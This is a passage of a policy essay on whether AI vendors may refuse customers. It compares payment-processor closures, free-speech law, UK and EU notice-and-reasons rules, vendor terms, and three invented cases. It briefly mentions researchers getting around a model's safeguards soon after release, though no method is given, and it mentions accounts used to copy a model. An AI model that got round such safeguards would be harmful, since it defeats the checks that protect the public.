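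Facebook's News Feed met that test, because Facebook decides what to promote and what to remove. The majority suggested that direct messages might not. In *S. Ct. Recognizes Platforms' Right to Choose What Appears in "Curated Feeds"*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh points to an earlier case that the Court cited, in which law schools had to admit military recruiters. The schools' recruiting services were not expressing anything, so the First Amendment did not protect the schools' refusal. The result could have been different if the law had dictated what happened in classes.

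Payment companies are probably closer to the recruiting service, because a company that processes a payment for a book expresses little about the book. The laws in *Moody* might have covered payment apps such as Venmo, according to AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas*, but the Court did not decide whether they did.

An AI vendor has a better free-speech claim than a payment network. Barthold argues that choosing a model's training data, goals and limits is an editorial decision, as protected as a newspaper's. He thinks calling AI a utility or a common carrier would not change that. He also argues that people have a constitutional right to receive what a model writes. That right restrains only governments, so it might have helped Legion against the Commerce Department's order but would not help Heartland against Anthropic.

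Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In the Character Technologies case, Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to treat them as protected because she saw no human choosing what to express. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts are hateful, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains. Since then, several lower courts have declined to treat algorithms that follow users' preferences as the platform's own expression, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest.

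Barthold answers that Barrett was only raising a question, and that a painter who splatters a canvas doesn't choose where each drop lands either. His argument is persuasive for deliberate limits that people wrote and can explain, such as Anthropic's ban on explicit content, but less so for a refusal that nobody at the company intended, as may have happened with Heartland.

A rule against cutting off competitors would be the least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Anthropic's executives gave a business reason for dropping Windsurf, and nobody would have taken Windsurf's continued access as a statement by Anthropic. Szóka (2025), in *The First Amendment's red line between the expressive and commercial realms*, notes that the Court repeated in *Moody* that publishers have never been immune from antitrust law. A law requiring Claude to write for both sides of a political argument would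 be much more vulnerable, because the Court held that a state may not override private speakers to improve the balance of views. But three justices thought the Court should have taken the states' common-carrier argument more seriously, so a future Court might reconsider it.

### Taking part in harm

Beyond free speech, a duty to serve everyone raises a moral objection, because it might make a company help with work it considers wrong. The gun sellers that Citigroup could stop lending to wanted loans, but a duty to answer every lawful request could make Anthropic's model help design a gun.

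Defenders of a duty to serve can answer that it need only cover accounts, so Anthropic could still decline to work on the gun. Anthropic's usage policy does not bar any line of business as such, so the duty would mainly require what the company says it already does.

That compromise would not help a publisher of erotic fiction, because the publisher needs the use that is restricted. To help the publisher, a duty to serve would have to cover what the model writes, and that version of the duty has the weakest legal basis and faces the strongest moral objection.

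### Whether vendors need discretion

Vendors can also argue that they cannot list every dangerous use in advance. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. A vendor that had to justify each new restriction to a court might leave such a gap open while it argued its case.

Critics reply that payment companies abused the same freedom. FIRE, a US free speech group, has collected examples:

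- PayPal suspended a user for buying a T-shirt by the heavy metal band Isis.
- Venmo restricted a woman who had repaid a friend for a meal at the Al-Aqsa Restaurant in the Bronx.
- In 2012 PayPal told Smashwords, an ebook distributor, to remove fiction that depicted rape, incest or bestiality. It later changed its policy to protect legal fiction.
- In 2022 PayPal closed the accounts of the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, and reopened them after a public outcry.

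FIRE chose these cases to support its argument, so we can't tell from them how often such mistakes happen. But in all of them the firms were reacting to words, names or opinions, and none involved an urgent technical danger like the one in Fable 5. A law could therefore leave vendors wide discretion over dangerous methods and much less over customers' views, although disputes about misinformation would fall between the two.

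FIRE wants payment companies to voluntarily stop acting against lawful expression. It does not ask for a duty to serve, and it warns that government regulation of these companies can also threaten free speech. Ramzanali and Rajan think voluntary promises rarely work, because companies have little reason to limit themselves unless lawmakers pressure them.

But a legal duty would need an enforcer. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Congress could choose the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or another agency. Officials would decide which refusals were unreasonable. The Pentagon recently tried to punish Anthropic for two restrictions on the military's use of Claude, and an agency that shared the Pentagon's opinion could use a neutrality law to press for the same result. Leaving enforcement to private lawsuits would reduce that risk but would favour customers who can afford to sue.

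### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have passed or considered laws that sound like a duty to serve but don't bind vendors. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to own or use "computational resources for lawful purposes", which include software and machine learning as well as hardware. Any government restriction that infringes on their rights to property and free expression must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, such as preventing fraud or harmful deepfakes.

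The act applies only to "government actions", which it defines as those of the state, its counties and cities, and their agencies, so Anthropic could close a Montana customer's account without breaking it. The act does not bind federal agencies, so it would not have stopped the Commerce Department's order over Fable 5. It most clearly protects someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer from a state or city that wants to stop them. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reported similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and a failed one in Idaho.

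Such a law might even help a vendor resist a duty to serve. If a Montana city ordered an AI company to accept a customer, the company could argue that the city was restricting the company's lawful use of its own computers.

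## What would a fair refusal look like?

A vendor that is free to refuse a customer can still do so unfairly. Three months' warning, a clear reason and somewhere to complain allow a customer to correct a mistake or move to another supplier, which a customer cut off overnight cannot do, even if the vendor had a good reason. Six safeguards help make a refusal fair, and the payment disputes mostly show what happens without them.

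- Published rules tell customers in advance what could cost them the service. Mastercard publishes Rule 5.12.7, but the rule lets it object to almost anything.
- Notice warns them before the service stops. itch.io hid its adult games without warning the developers.
- Reasons let them answer the charge. Visa defended its block on WikiLeaks with legal advice that it would not publish.
- An appeal puts the decision before someone who can reverse it. Mastercard's rules let an acquirer ask for a review of a charge, but not the merchant.
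- Time to move limits the damage. Citigroup offered this to gun sellers who rejected its conditions.
- Disclosure of government requests shows customers whom to challenge. The Chicago bank's payday lender could not see what the FDIC had written to the bank.

Publishing rules achieves little if the rules don't limit what the company can do. Keith Barnett, a payments lawyer, says processors' terms more or less allow them to remove a merchant for any reason (Barnett, Willis and McCrory (2026), in *The Debanking Debate*). The detailed rules may be outside those terms. Cathy Beardsley, who runs Segpay, a payment company for adult sites, says banks and card companies scan merchants' sites every month for words on their lists, and Segpay then has to get the merchants to clean up their sites. A merchant may learn that a word is forbidden only when told to delete it.

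### The PayPal account that came back

Beardsley was speaking to Rainey Reitman, a civil liberties campaigner who co-founded the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Reitman's book *Transaction Denied* (2026) also describes a case of her own. In 2011 she was working with Courage to Resist, a group that campaigned to free Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had leaked the State Department cables to WikiLeaks. PayPal suddenly froze the group's account. According to Reason's review of the book, *Bankers Scouring Porn Sites. Payment Processors Punishing Journalists*, PayPal's representatives alluded to the PATRIOT Act, a US anti-terrorism law, but would not explain further.

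The group argued with PayPal without success, so it issued a press release, and PayPal quickly reversed its decision. Reitman concluded that no law had required the freeze, because otherwise PayPal "wouldn't have changed their mind just because people were tweeting at them".

PayPal unfroze the account after bad publicity, which is good evidence that no law required it to keep the account frozen, since publicity does not cancel a legal duty. It is weaker evidence that PayPal had no legal concern. The company may have frozen the account while it checked something, and the publicity may only have sped up the check. The review does not give PayPal's side.

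In both cases, publicity took the place of an appeal. The same happened with the Free Speech Union, whose accounts PayPal reopened after an outcry in 2022. Campaign groups know how to attract reporters, but a tobacco wholesaler with the same complaint would probably have had its accounts stay frozen. Reitman wants the law to require more openness about closures and a proper appeals process.

### What British law now requires

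Britain has gone some way towards fair refusal. In July 2023 the government promised reform after several high-profile cases in which companies had allegedly closed accounts over customers' personal or political beliefs (HM Treasury, *The Payment Services Contract Terminations Amendment Regulations 2024 Policy Note*, 2024). The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *In a nutshell new termination provisions for PSR contracts*, 2026).

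*The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025) require a bank or payment company to give 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract, up from two months. The company must give reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, and explain how to complain, first to the company and then, if the customer is eligible, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes with financial firms.

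These rights apply only to contracts signed since the rules took effect, so a customer who opened an ordinary account twenty years ago is still entitled to only two months' notice and no explanation. The rules also cover ending a contract but not a freeze like the one on Courage to Resist. They regulate how a company refuses a customer but don't limit its reasons, so a bank that wrote "we are closing your account because you sell guns" would satisfy the duty to give reasons.

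The exceptions are wide. A company need not give notice or reasons if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the service for a serious crime, if it cannot complete its identity checks, or if certain authorities require the closure. The first draft of the rules required a "reasonable belief" that a serious crime was involved. The Treasury lowered the standard to suspicion after the industry objected that belief was hard to reconcile with the lower thresholds in financial crime law, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK payment services final rules limiting rights for PSPs*.

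A middle category covers customers who harass staff or gave false information when signing up. The company can drop them without 90 days' notice but must still explain why without delay. This distinction between the right to a reason and the right to more time is useful for AI vendors, although none of these rules binds them, because selling access to a model is not a payment service.

### The EU's rules for online platforms

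The EU gives similar rights to businesses that reach consumers through an online platform, such as a marketplace or an app store. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) requires platforms to list in their terms the grounds on which they may suspend or remove a business. A platform that removes a business must send it reasons at least 30 days beforehand. If the platform only restricts some of the business's products, it must send reasons by the time the restriction starts. The reasons must refer to the specific facts, including the contents of any complaint from a third party. Platforms must also run a complaints system, unless they are small companies.

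Suppose a Dutch studio sold games to German players through itch.io in July 2025. Hiding a product can count as a restriction, so itch.io probably owed the studio a statement of reasons by the time it hid the studio's games. Stripe, whose banking partners would not permit explicit content, helped cause that decision but owed the studio no statement, because the regulation excludes online payment services.

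They also mostly don't cover AI vendors. A covered service must help businesses start transactions with consumers, whereas a vendor that sells access to a model supplies a component of other businesses' products. The start-up behind the paralegal's research tool would have no claim. A vendor that ran a shop where developers offered their own AI tools to the public would be more likely to be covered, at least for that shop.

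The regulation was still in force in autumn 2026, but it may not last. The European Commission proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks on a final text could not start because the Parliament had not agreed its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

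Repealing the P2B Regulation would also disrupt the Digital Markets Act, which uses some of the regulation's definitions. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, argues that legislators would have to renegotiate that act first and should use the opportunity to adapt it to AI. Britain kept the regulation's article on notice and reasons in its own law after Brexit, so an EU repeal would not remove it there.

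### What AI vendors promise

Since AI vendors are mostly unregulated, a refused customer has to rely on the vendor's own terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual subscribers, and OpenAI's cybersecurity checks cover its most capable hacking models.

| Safeguard | UK payment contracts signed since April 2026 | EU platform rules | Anthropic, individual subscribers | OpenAI, cyber models |
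|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days | 30 days before full removal | None if it believes the customer broke the terms | Warnings before it cuts off one identified user |
| Reasons | Specific enough to understand | Specific facts and the rule applied | Not promised | An error code for cyber policy |
| Appeal | To the company, then the ombudsman if eligible | To the platform, with outside mediation available | To Anthropic | To OpenAI's support staff |

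Anthropic's terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes could expose it or others to harm "of any type, including reputational harms". That clause resembles Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, which covers what merchants sell rather than how people use a service.

Refunds depend on the reason for the closure. Suppose a subscriber pays $240 for a year through Anthropic's website and loses her account after three months. She gets nothing back if Anthropic closed it for a breach, and $180 for the remaining nine months if it closed it for any other reason. Anthropic decides which reason applies, so it keeps the $180 if it finds a breach. The sum is trivial for Anthropic, but this is a good reason to let someone else check the finding. Anthropic may also delete her stored material when it closes the account, and the terms do not promise her time to copy it first.

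Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a business customer wrongly accused of breaking the rules may get no notice, although one accused of nothing gets 30 days' notice.

The consumer terms also allow Anthropic to comply with official "requests or requirements" about the use of its services. A requirement can be challenged in court, as Legion LegalTech tried to do, but a request may leave nothing to challenge. Anthropic announced the Commerce Department's order in June, and OpenAI disclosed the White House's request when it launched GPT-5.6. Both disclosures were voluntary, and Anthropic's consumer terms do not commit it to making another.

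OpenAI's safeguards are more detailed, but it promises human review and warnings only when suspending a single identified user, not a whole firm.

A vendor could show whether its appeals work by publishing how many it receives, how many succeed and how long they take.

### The case for keeping quiet

Reasons and warnings help dishonest customers as well as honest ones. Suppose a company uses 300 accounts to copy a vendor's model by training its own model on the answers. The vendor closes 20 of the accounts and explains that they shared a payment card. The company changes the cards on the other 280 and continues. With 90 days' notice, it could also finish the copying on those 20 accounts.

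Banks face a similar problem because the law forbids them to tell customers about suspicious-activity reports. Anthony points out that one of the most common triggers for a report is a transaction just under $10,000, because the customer may be trying to avoid the separate report that banks must file on larger cash transactions. A florist who deposits $9,600 after Mother's Day looks the same as a drug dealer splitting up his cash. If the bank could explain its suspicion, the florist could show her till receipts, but the dealer would also learn to make smaller deposits.

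A second rule stops banks from sharing confidential information they receive from their supervisors, so the Chicago bank probably could not have shown its payday lender the FDIC's letters. Anthony wants to lift both bans but would not force banks to explain closures, because he expects customers to avoid banks that don't explain them. That seems optimistic, since few people ask about closures when they choose a bank.

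AI vendors generally have no such legal duty of silence, so their argument depends on the practical risk. That risk is a strong reason not to reveal how they detect misuse and not to give notice to someone who is attacking a system. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the other safeguards.

The owner of the 300 accounts learns nothing new from a published rule against copying models. A vendor can also name the rule without revealing what raised its suspicion. For example, it can say "we closed this account because we believe it was used to train another model" without mentioning the payment card. OpenAI does this with its error code, which identifies a cyber safeguard as the reason the request was blocked but not the pattern that triggered it.

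The British rules drop the duty to explain whenever the company suspects serious crime. If banks explain every other closure, a customer who gets no explanation can guess what the bank suspects. The bank also judges its own suspicion, and that suspicion may be the kind of pretext the OCC warned about. Willis, one of the lawyers on Barnett's podcast, advises companies to keep persuasive records of any money-laundering concerns. Good records help honest companies defend themselves, but a company can also write them to justify a decision it has already made.

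An independent reviewer could read the evidence without passing it to the customer. The OCC did a similar review at nine banks and found messages about customers' politics that those customers could never have obtained. No reviewer could check every AI ban. Anthropic closed 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, nearly 8,000 a day, and many were probably obvious fraud. But a reviewer could examine a random sample and hear appeals from customers who depend on the service for their work. The reviewer would need access to the vendor's logs and the power to restore an account. Complaining to the vendor's own support staff does not get a customer that kind of review.

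Delayed disclosure would protect detection methods for as long as they are useful. A vendor could explain a closure fully after six months, or once it had replaced the method. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5, publicly describing the workaround after training a safeguard against it. Delayed disclosure of a bank's suspicious-activity reports would require a change in the law.

Government requests could follow the same pattern. Anthony has drafted a law requiring any official who asks a financial institution to close an account, even informally, to justify the request in writing and name any law the customer may be breaking. The institution would then have a document that a court or a reviewer could examine later, even if the customer did not see it at once. A similar rule for AI would have required the White House offices to give written reasons for each customer they turned down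 for the GPT-5.6 preview.

### Three customers

The safeguards are easier to judge with particular customers in mind. The three below are invented, and the vendor has published rules like Anthropic's.

| Customer | Easy to justify | Hard to justify | Impossible to justify under the vendor's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed gun shop that wants a shop assistant for its website | Declining to explain how to make a rifle fire automatically | Declining to say which replacement trigger fits a rifle | Closing the account because the shop sells guns |
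| A security firm that wants a model that finds software flaws | Withholding the strongest model while nobody else sells an equal | Withholding it once attackers can download an equal | Refusing to let the firm use an ordinary model for its reports |
| A software company with a foreign owner | Ending access under a published ownership rule, with notice | Ending the same access overnight, with no new threat | Closing an employee's account over her passport alone |

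#### The gun shop

The assistant would answer questions about stock, opening hours and the documents a buyer needs. The vendor's policy bars work on weapons but does not exclude any line of business, so the vendor has no grounds to refuse the shop. The trigger question is difficult because fitting a lawful part is arguably modifying a weapon. The vendor can decline that question and let the assistant refer the buyer to the staff, with little harm to the shop. The vendor should not count such questions as misuse by the shop, which cannot control what its visitors type.

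The shop's access may also depend on the start-up that built the assistant. If the start-up's policy is stricter than the model vendor's, the start-up should say that the refusal is its own, so the shop knows it can buy the same model from someone else.

A vendor could publish a rule against gun sellers, give a gun shop 90 days' notice and explain the decision honestly. BankUnited was equally frank when it told a Miami gun seller that the problem was his industry. But even the best procedure would only give the shop time to find another supplier, and the shop would still lose the service for doing something lawful.

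#### The security firm

The vendor can justify withholding its strongest model from this firm without suspecting the firm of anything, because a mistake could be serious and checking every applicant takes time. It should still tell the firm what is missing, for example "We could not confirm that your clients agreed to these tests" instead of "you are not eligible", so that the firm has something to fix. The vendor should also set a date to reconsider, because its reason for refusing weakens as open-weight models catch up.

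If the vendor approves the firm and later sees something suspicious, it can reasonably suspend access at once and keep its detection method secret. How much access it suspends then matters more than whether it gives notice. Suppose the firm has 12 analysts and the suspension lasts seven days, five of them working days. The firm loses up to 60 days of work if the vendor suspends everyone, but only up to five if it suspends just the analyst it suspects. If the firm has given the vendor an identifier for each analyst, suspending everyone is hard to defend unless the whole firm is under suspicion. An independent reviewer would be most useful in these cases, because the vendor has the best reasons for secrecy and the firm has the most to lose from a mistake.

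#### The foreign-owned company

The third customer is the Amsterdam software firm whose Singapore holding company is controlled by a company in Shenzhen. The secrecy objection hardly applies, since the firm already knows who owns it. The vendor can name the rule and the shareholding it relied on, and the firm can point out a mistake about either.

The vendor also doesn't usually need to act overnight. The firm has done nothing wrong, and the risk from its ownership hasn't suddenly grown, so it should get the longest notice of the three customers. A vendor that suspects the firm of copying its model can act faster, but it should give that as the reason. A vendor obeying a government order that takes effect immediately can't give notice, but it can refund unused fees and, unless the law forbids it, say who gave the order.

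An appeal would help if the vendor was mistaken about the firm's ownership, or if the Shenzhen company sold its stake to the Dutch managers. The vendor should then restore the firm's access and stored data, as the EU's rules require of a platform that reverses its decision. An appeal would not help a firm that thought the rule unfair, because the reviewer would check only whether the vendor had followed the rule.
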